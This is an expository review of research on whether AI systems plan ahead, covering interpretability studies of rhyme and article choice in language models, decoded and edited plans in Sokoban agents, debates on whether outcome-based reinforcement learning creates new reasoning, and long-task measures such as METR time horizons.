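The best-known evidence that a language model plans comes from a study of rhyme in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

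*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team found some of the model's features representing "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. A feature is a pattern in the activations that ideally corresponds to one concept. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the model could end the line with "green" even though that word did not rhyme.

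The first intervention is good evidence for both kinds of planning. It changed the final word and also the words before it to suit the new ending, since "like a starving" leads naturally to an animal and "a powerful" does not. Nainani and colleagues add that features for "habit" were active at the same point, so the model seems to have had two endings available. Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence is a few examples from one proprietary model, and that outside researchers cannot reproduce it. Later studies have therefore used models with publicly available parameters.

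### A or an

Hanna and Ameisen looked for simpler forms of planning in five models from the open Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In the main task, the models completed sentences, such as one about financial records, in which they had to choose "a" or "an" before naming a profession or object. The dataset had 458 descriptions, of which 105 required "an".

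All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but the two smallest also wrote it every time "an" was correct. Performance on "an" improved with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of these cases right. In a similar task, the models had to complete "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is" or "are". Some smaller models could calculate that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so an inability to work out the answer does not fully explain the smaller models' difficulty.

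To look for plans, the researchers used transcoders, additional networks that imitate parts of a model and break its activations down into features. They then traced which features influenced which. In the example about financial records, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. These activated features that favoured "an", making that word more likely.

They tested this explanation by changing the planning features, which they selected by a fixed rule. Setting the features to zero in examples that a model had got right lowered performance on "an", and multiplying them by five in examples that it had got wrong raised performance on "an" sharply. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the more common article and a model can default to it.

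Boosting also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They appear to have the same mechanism as the largest model but to use it less reliably. When they failed, far fewer planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen call this planning "nascent".

Hanna and Ameisen give evidence against two simpler explanations. The first is that the features for "accountant" directly raise the probability of "an" because the two words often occur together. When the researchers boosted these features while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. But they also found planning before phrases like "is 1 dog", which are unlikely to be stored as units. They had less success with the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

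These results are fairly strong because the interventions changed the choice of article in the expected direction. But the planning is very short, since the model anticipates one word and adjusts the word immediately before it.

### Rhyme without much preparation

A couplet gives a model more room to plan, since the whole second line can lead up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen model generate 985 first lines on 43 topics, then asked each of the five models for a second line. The largest of the five produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme.

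Tracing how the larger Qwen models rhyme two lines of verse revealed a mechanism that starts late. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan. As the line nears its end, features that detect this make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound, which makes rhyming words more likely.

Researchers tested for forward planning by suppressing the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and adding features for a different sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so the features affected a word several tokens later.

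To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether the rest of the line had adapted to the new rhyme. They took second lines written with and without the intervention, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish them while again steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had planned backward, the lines written under the intervention should have ended in the new rhyme more often than the original lines, but the rates were about the same. Without steering, the model finished the altered lines with the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. The intervention had changed the wording, but there was little sign that the new wording prepared for the new rhyme.

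In a few of the largest model's couplets, however, features for a particular word, such as "night", were active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated these features in the middle of children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that fitted the word, such as "had a recurring dream". This looks like backward planning over a few words, but it occurred in only a small minority of couplets and depended on how strongly the researchers activated the features.

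### A broader study with a different answer

In a January 2026 study, Maar and colleagues found planning to be much more widespread. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and concluded that all of them plan implicitly to some extent.

Their method does not need transcoders. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they averaged its activations at the end of many first lines with each rhyme. They subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added it to the model's activations as it read a new line. They did this at only one token, usually the last word of the first line. With most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

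The words before the rhyme changed as well. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters originally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether such wording prepares for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second. They then had each model finish the second line with no sign that it came from a poem. If the wording had prepared for the rhyme, the models should still choose a word that fits the rhyme more often than chance. Every model did, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at close to the normal rate.

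Hanna and Ameisen's test measured something different, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this one. They left the first line in place and steered the model towards the new rhyme in both versions they compared. These influences were so strong that any small contribution from the wording would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so their test was probably more sensitive. It could also detect preparation over a very short distance, since "bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely even if the model settled on the rhyme only four words before the end. The two attention components that carried the rhyme in this Gemma model had most of their effect towards the end of the line. The results are compatible if models often prepare for a rhyme over the last few words but rarely build the whole line around it.

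Maar and colleagues also tested the choice of article, using questions whose answers needed "a" or "an" before them. Steering at the question mark changed both the answer and the article before it in all 23 models. The two studies agree about the mechanism of this simpler kind of planning and differ mainly on how small a model can have it.

### The answer depends on what counts as a plan

A stricter definition gives a more negative result. Nainani and colleagues count a feature as part of a plan only if it represents a specific future token and suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the future token, and removes the future token from the output. They call it improvisation if the feature matters only just before the model writes the future token.

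The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". It found a good rhyme without planning for "habit". No feature met the conditions for planning, and features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where information about its sound combined with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab".

Nainani and colleagues' definition requires a particular word, so it could miss a looser plan in which a model settles on a sound at the start of the line but not on which word to use. Maar and colleagues would count this as forward planning because they steer the model towards a whole family of rhymes. Both definitions are reasonable, but a finding that a model "does not plan" may mean only that it does not plan the exact word.

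The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to write a program that sorts pairs by their second element. Features for the digit 1 were active when the model was about to write a comma, eight tokens before the 1 that selects the second element. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the program failed its test. Of 60 tasks that the model could solve, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They excluded the rest, some because the future token already appeared in the prompt or the intervention produced nonsense.

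That last problem affects most experiments of this kind. Suppressing a feature strongly enough can disrupt the model in general, so the intended word may disappear for reasons unrelated to planning. An intervention is therefore better evidence of planning when it leads to a different, sensible line, as in the rabbit and habit example, than when it only prevents the original line.

### Where the intervention takes place

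Steering at the last word of the first line also may not show that the model plans ahead. If we change the activations at "brick" to resemble those at "pain", the model may behave as if the line had ended with "pain". It could use that information only when it needs a rhyme. The ending would then change because we altered the model's representation of the first line, even if it had no plan for the next one.

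The line break is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own, so information about the rhyme is present there only if the model has moved it there. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) compared the two positions in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could identify the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break, especially in larger models. But on ordinary text, similar probes could predict a token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on token frequency.

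Ma and Rui then checked whether the models used this information. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fear", copied its activations at one position, and inserted them while the model continued a line ending in "fright". If the second line then rhymed with "fear", the activations at that position had influenced the rhyme. The table shows how often the rhyme switched across five such pairs of lines when they replaced the activations in every layer.

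| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters relied on the line break. In its early layers, the information that determined the rhyme was at the last word, and around layer 30 it moved to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the components that carry information between positions. The larger Llama model also had rhyme information at the line break, but replacing it made almost no difference. A probe can therefore find a future word in activations that the model does not use to produce that word.

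Maar and colleagues had seen a similar pattern. They could steer every model at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The other models may still plan by looking back at the rhyme word partway through the second line and preparing the ending over the last few words, much as the Qwen models do. They seem to lack the early, separate representation of the ending that Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to have. Ma and Rui's study used only five pairs of lines and one kind of poem, so it doesn't show how common such representations are in other writing.

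### Why longer plans might be rare

Together, these experiments give good evidence that pre-trained language models can anticipate a word and adjust the text just before it. Evidence for plans that shape a whole line is limited to a few models and examples, and all of these plans cover far less text than a coding task with dozens of turns. Most of the models tested are small, so larger ones may plan further ahead.

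Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning develops late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent a future word and also learn how to prepare for it, which works differently for articles than for rhymes. Models may learn simpler ways to reduce the loss until those run out. On this view, they would learn to plan piece by piece, starting with common cases that affect many predictions. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for rhymes and articles, as did Maar and colleagues, which fits this explanation.

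Teacher forcing may also reduce the pressure to plan, as it does in the star graph. If a model fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", it incurs a loss on that one token, and the training text then supplies "an". Later training could change this. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models further trained to follow instructions. Nainani and colleagues found that such training improved planning that already existed. Before this training, their Gemma model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of 13 planning tasks, and in one failure it had features for both the right formula and a wrong one. When they suppressed the features for the wrong formula, the model wrote the right one.

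Instruction training often still consists of imitating examples. In reinforcement learning, however, a model has to continue from its own earlier choices, including the bad ones, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may do more to encourage planning.

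## Does training on outcomes alone teach an agent to plan?

An agent's score can rise during reinforcement learning because it has learned to plan or because it has learned useful habits. The clearest evidence that rewards can produce planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game small enough that researchers can read an agent's intended route from its activations and compare it with the moves the agent then makes.

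### Sokoban and its rewards

A Sokoban player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues used a version with an 8-by-8 grid, four boxes and four targets. An episode ends when every box is on a target or after roughly 115 to 120 steps.

The agent receives the following rewards, with a discount factor of 0.97:

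- −0.01 for every step;
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target;
- −1 for pushing a box off a target;
- +10 for getting all four boxes onto targets.

The agent earns points for single boxes along the way, so this is not a pure outcome reward. But no reward depends on how the agent chooses its moves, and the points for single boxes can encourage short-sighted play. Suppose pushing a box onto the nearest target would block the only path to another box. The agent would gain 1 point immediately but lose the 10 points for finishing. If we ignore the smaller rewards, the discounted 10 points are worth more than 1 point now as long as the agent could finish within about 75 steps. Training should therefore favour keeping the path open, but the agent has to discover that the push would block it.

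### An agent without an explicit world model

Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate model of the game and no search procedure. The network keeps a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. It updates each square's numbers using those of neighbouring squares. Before every move, it runs through all three layers three times (each run is called a tick), then outputs the move and an estimate of the return.

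The researchers trained this agent on 900,000 levels for 250 million transitions, each an action and its result. It then solved 97.3% of new levels of the same type. It also solved more of the harder levels if the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first. An agent that plans could use this time to improve its plan, but the researchers could not tell from behaviour alone whether the agent was planning or following a complicated set of habits.

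### Reading the agent's route from its activations

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might represent a plan as a set of directions attached to squares. They looked for two concepts:

- whether the agent will step onto a given square later in the episode, and from which direction;
- whether a box will leave a given square later, and in which direction the agent will push it.

Each concept has five possible values: the four directions and "never". The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode ended.

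They then trained probes to predict these values from the network's activations. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at the square being predicted and had 160 parameters, which left them little capacity to compute a route themselves. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. If the control had done equally well, the researchers could have learned nothing about the agent from the predictions.

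Probes on the agent's activations predicted the direction of a box much better than the control did. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. When the probes used a square and its neighbours, those on the agent's activations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 for each of the four directions, while the control scored between 0.40 and 0.42. Probes that used only the single square were almost as good, so the agent seems to store each part of its route at the matching place in its memory.

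The researchers also tested whether the agent stores a timed list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes for the action the agent would take one to ten steps later were only slightly better than the control, so the plan is apparently more like a route on a map than a list of instructions.

### How the plans form

The decoded directions usually joined up into paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these paths grow from one tick to the next, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method in which two searches start at opposite ends and meet in the middle. With three options at each step of a ten-step route, a search from one end might have to cover 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, whereas two five-step searches would cover only 2 × 3⁵, or 486.

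The agent also revised its plans. In one level, the probes first showed a short but impossible route for a box, then a longer one that avoided the obstacle. In another, the agent changed which target it would use for a box. These examples suggest that the agent evaluates its plans. Evaluation is the hardest of the three parts of the planning test to establish, and the evidence for it here consists mostly of such examples.

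Extra time improved the plans. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plan became a better predictor of what the agent eventually did over the 15 additional ticks of computation. Among versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million transitions of training, those with more accurate decoded plans gained more from extra time on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels. This is only a correlation, and both the plans' accuracy and the benefit from extra time might have increased simply because the agent was getting better at the game.

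A set of 200 designed levels provides stronger evidence. Each has a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns 1 point but blocks the corridor. The agent normally solved none of these levels, but it solved the vast majority when it had time to compute before moving. The board was the same in both cases, so a fixed response to the board cannot explain the difference. The result also shows that an agent that can plan can still act short-sightedly if it must move before finishing its plan.

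### Changing the plan to change the route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans influence behaviour by editing them. They built levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and others in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short option. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random patterns of similar strength.

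| Layer edited | Agent takes long path | Same, random pattern | Box takes long route | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, so some of the rerouting probably came from general disruption. But disruption cannot explain most of the effect, particularly for the box routes in the third layer. After an edit, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the new route.

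The researchers used similar edits to help the agent in the corridor levels. Inserting a direction that represented stepping into the corridor let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed when given no extra time. This result is especially good evidence that the agent uses the plans, because an edit that merely damaged the network would be unlikely to improve its play.

### How the network builds a route

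*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the algorithm in another DRC agent, which had trained for 2 billion steps. The agent has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. In some channels, a high number at a square means that a box there will move right. Others do the same for other directions or for the agent's own movement. The paper identifies 59 of these "path channels".

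They tested this classification by erasing what a channel had stored from earlier steps while letting the network recompute the channel's value from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

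The network builds a route using kernels, small grids of learned weights that it applies at every square. The process has four parts:

1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and activate path channels next to them.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen these fragments. If "right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, and a backward kernel extends the path in the opposite direction. Weaker kernels add turns, so the network tends to continue straight ahead until something is in the way.
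3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The plan extension kernels carry these back along the path, which erases its last few steps and allows another route to emerge.
4. Where routes conflict, the channels for different directions suppress one another until the strongest remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by intervening on the network. When they changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, the network planned a route through the wall. When they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active.

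The plan extension kernels represent how a move changes a position, which is part of what a world model does. The designers built the agent to be "model-free", but it still learned something about how the game works. The kernels also affect how far ahead the agent can plan. The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and its representations of long paths tended to fade. Strengthening the kernels by a factor of 1.4 allowed it to solve a 40 by 40 level, though it needed a substitute output stage because the original works only at the training size.

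The agent's training reward penalised every step, but its path channels do not represent the length of a route. The agent usually chooses shorter routes because their two ends connect sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it choose the longer of two paths. They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and note that its internal way of valuing routes differs harmlessly from the reward it trained on.

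### How far the Sokoban result extends

These studies provide strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce planning in a network that starts without it. But the setting is unusually favourable. The agent sees the entire board, every move has a predictable result, and the playable area has only 64 squares. The network's memory also has the same layout as the board, which makes it easy for the network to build a route one square at a time and for researchers to find that route.

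Both studies analyse the same architecture. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately, but they could not interpret 21 of the original network's channels. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in DRC agents of other sizes and preliminary evidence in a ResNet, a more common type of network with no memory between moves. They still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

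We also cannot tell from these studies whether planning would have developed without rewards for single boxes, because neither team tested a reward for solving the level alone. Box rewards give an untrained agent something to learn from before it has ever finished a level. Both teams used the same rewards for boxes and for finishing, but Taufeeque and colleagues report a penalty of 0.1 per step, ten times the figure in Bush and colleagues' study.

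### How rewarding answers changes written reasoning

Language models provide a closer test of training on outcomes alone. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer or runs tests on its code, and the model is rewarded for passing. Some developers add a small reward for separating the reasoning from the answer, but no part of the reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

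DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, is the best-known model trained this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method has a pre-trained model generate its own reasoning, then reinforces the patterns that lead to correct answers. DeepSeek also applied the method without supervised fine-tuning first. DeepSeek-R1 came to write long stretches of reasoning in which it sometimes stopped, identified a mistake and tried something else. Its developers called some of these corrections "aha moments".

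GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, can produce this behaviour without rewarding it directly. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and checks its work in four of them. Three of those four are correct, compared with three of the other 12. The average advantage is then about +0.77 for the attempts with a check and about −0.26 for the others, so training makes checking more likely. Answers also become longer because checking takes extra words, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

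Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured such a change in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that they trained with GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning. On AIME problems, its average response grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. It used "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3, and its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The Sokoban network had no example plans to copy, so it had to develop its method during training. But a pre-trained language model has already been trained on many examples of people checking their work, considering alternatives and changing their minds. Reinforcement learning might teach the model new ways to reason, or only make it use these patterns more often.

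### What many attempts reveal

Researchers usually investigate this question with pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time on a single attempt has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt success rate to 60%, the model would be far more useful, but it would not have solved a problem that it could not solve before.

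Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

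Because a model with hundreds of attempts could guess the right number, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had solved 25 problems on which its accuracy was below 5%. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25 such problems, with valid reasoning for 23. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

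The researchers also found that the original models were already reasonably likely to produce the trained models' reasoning. They conclude that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but reduces the range of problems they can solve at all. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did expand that range.

Pass@k is less informative when a benchmark is too easy. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models solve nearly every problem in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts. They take this as a sign that common training methods mostly sharpen existing solutions, but it also leaves almost no room on these benchmarks for a trained model to show that it can solve something new.

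### The case for new ability

Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* repeats the pass@k comparison and reports that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such results partly to measures that account for the reasoning path and partly to longer, carefully controlled training.

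*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities could arise when training improves small steps the model can already perform, which the model can then combine into solutions it could not previously produce. Suppose a problem requires 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and would have less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raised its accuracy on each step to 95%, it would succeed in about 36% of single attempts. Training would have created the ability to solve the problem by making the model more reliable at steps it could already perform. The two sides may therefore disagree partly about whether to measure ability by individual steps or whole problems.

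This explanation holds only if the model gets enough reward to improve those steps. On the hardest problems, many groups contain only failed attempts, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from these groups. Cai and colleagues tested this limit in June 2026 with five models. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. They then gave the models a few worked solutions from a teacher, for problems at the edge of what each model could solve, before continuing with reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, this raised the average to 9.8 points above that of the original models.

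Cai and colleagues' result shows that reinforcement learning can be part of a process that extends a model's abilities. It does not show that outcome rewards alone are enough, because the teacher supplied successful reasoning that the models had not found themselves. The Sokoban agent had no teacher, but it received points for partial progress.

### A few decisions can redirect a response

Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much of the trained model's improvement they could transfer to the original. They ran both versions of Qwen3-4B side by side on 120 AIME problems. The original model generated the response, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's token.

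Replacing only about 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the improvement from training. The responses also became nearly as long as the trained model's. A small replacement can have such a large effect because everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. In one successful response, the trained model's "Wait" came after a total of 809, and the text then continued with a check for double-counting.

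The researchers next tried to reproduce the improvement with simple rules. Making the original model start every response with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%, but forcing it to write "Wait" at certain points reduced accuracy to 4.5%. An evaluation helps only if it comes at a suitable place and leads to a useful change, and adding "Wait" does not ensure either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may improve a model's sense of when its reasoning has gone wrong. They have not tested this directly, and most of the replacements they examined in successful responses to the hardest problems were ordinary changes of wording.

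They also compared the three systems over many attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model | Original with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's advantage disappears by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the combined system does better than the trained model, so the trained model's choices have value that its own pass@256 does not measure. The combined system may do better because it keeps more of the original model's variety. Its lead over the original model is less certain, because the margin of error includes zero. It also has to run both models for every token. Zhang and colleagues state that their findings do not establish that training creates reasoning the original model could never have produced.

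Outcome rewards clearly make language models check and revise their work more often, and make correct answers more likely on a single attempt. Current evidence is mixed on whether these rewards create new reasoning without outside help, and most of it comes from fairly small models that write one reply to a self-contained problem. Yue and colleagues suggest that discovering new strategies may take better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment. Coding agents already have this kind of interaction.

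## Does finishing a long task show that an agent plans?

A coding agent can work through sixty turns and pass the tests without much planning, because success on a long task also depends on carrying out each step without error and keeping track of the state, such as which files the agent has already changed. A success rate measures these two abilities together with the ability to choose a good plan.

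*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. In its example, an agent that books flights might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and choose by cost and travel time. Even with this sensible plan, the agent could misread the price of the fortieth flight.

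An agent can keep track of the state in a long task without a large context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of long-horizon agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note that the software around a model can summarise earlier steps so that a long task fits in a short context. Better software can therefore help the same model complete longer tasks, even if the model plans no better.

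### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and it can never repair one. Its chance of completing $H$ steps is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^H.$$

The success rate falls to a level $s$ after $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. It falls to half after about 69 steps if $p$ is 0.99, and after about 693 if $p$ is 0.999. Sinha and colleagues use this result to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A rise in $p$ from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a single question, but it makes the task an agent can complete at a given success rate about ten times longer.

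The formula also shows why a success rate is weak evidence of planning. An agent that finds a 40-step route and gets 99% of its steps right will succeed about 67% of the time. An agent that takes an inefficient 100-step route but gets 99.6% of its steps right will succeed about as often, because its better execution makes up for its worse planning.

Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so the formula can be too pessimistic. A coding agent may introduce a bug, see a test fail, and fix the bug two turns later. If an agent with a $p$ of 0.99 notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and its 50% point moves from 69 steps to about 693 (ignoring the extra steps that repairs take). The formula can also be too optimistic, because one mistake may make the next more likely.

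### Supplying the plan and testing the rest

Sinha and colleagues tested a model on a task that didn't require it to plan. They gave it a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words served as the plan, since they specified what to look up and when.

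The first tests used models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give a 50% chance, so accuracy must have fallen after the first turn. Larger models lasted considerably longer, although the task required no additional knowledge.

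To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier answers contain mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled 100 turns of correct history almost perfectly, but their own errors still made them more likely to make others.

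Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning were about as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in its context, or removing the model's earlier reasoning from its context may help. If the first explanation is right, rewarding outcomes can enable a model to complete longer tasks by improving only its execution. Telling models to check their previous totals worked less well, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

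In another test, the models received many words at once and had to give the final total in a single reply. The table shows the longest list that each of four reasoning models could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy per step that would produce this result, calculated with the formula.

| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
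| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

These scores are mainly of historical interest, since all four models date from 2025 and have newer successors. They still show that a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step can separate a list of 120 words from one of more than 2,000. Without written reasoning, even very large models of the time could not handle more than six words.

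The experiment is good evidence that models can fail at long tasks for reasons other than poor planning. It does not fully separate execution from state tracking, because the running total is a state that the model has to carry forward. Models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. The task also gives no credit for correcting a mistake, though in real work that may matter as much as avoiding one.

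### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

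METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

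Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded values for the 50% horizon.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

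Time horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

If random slips at a constant rate caused every failure, the compounding formula would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured 80% horizon is much lower, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's results for GPT-5 support this. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that an agent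 has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length.

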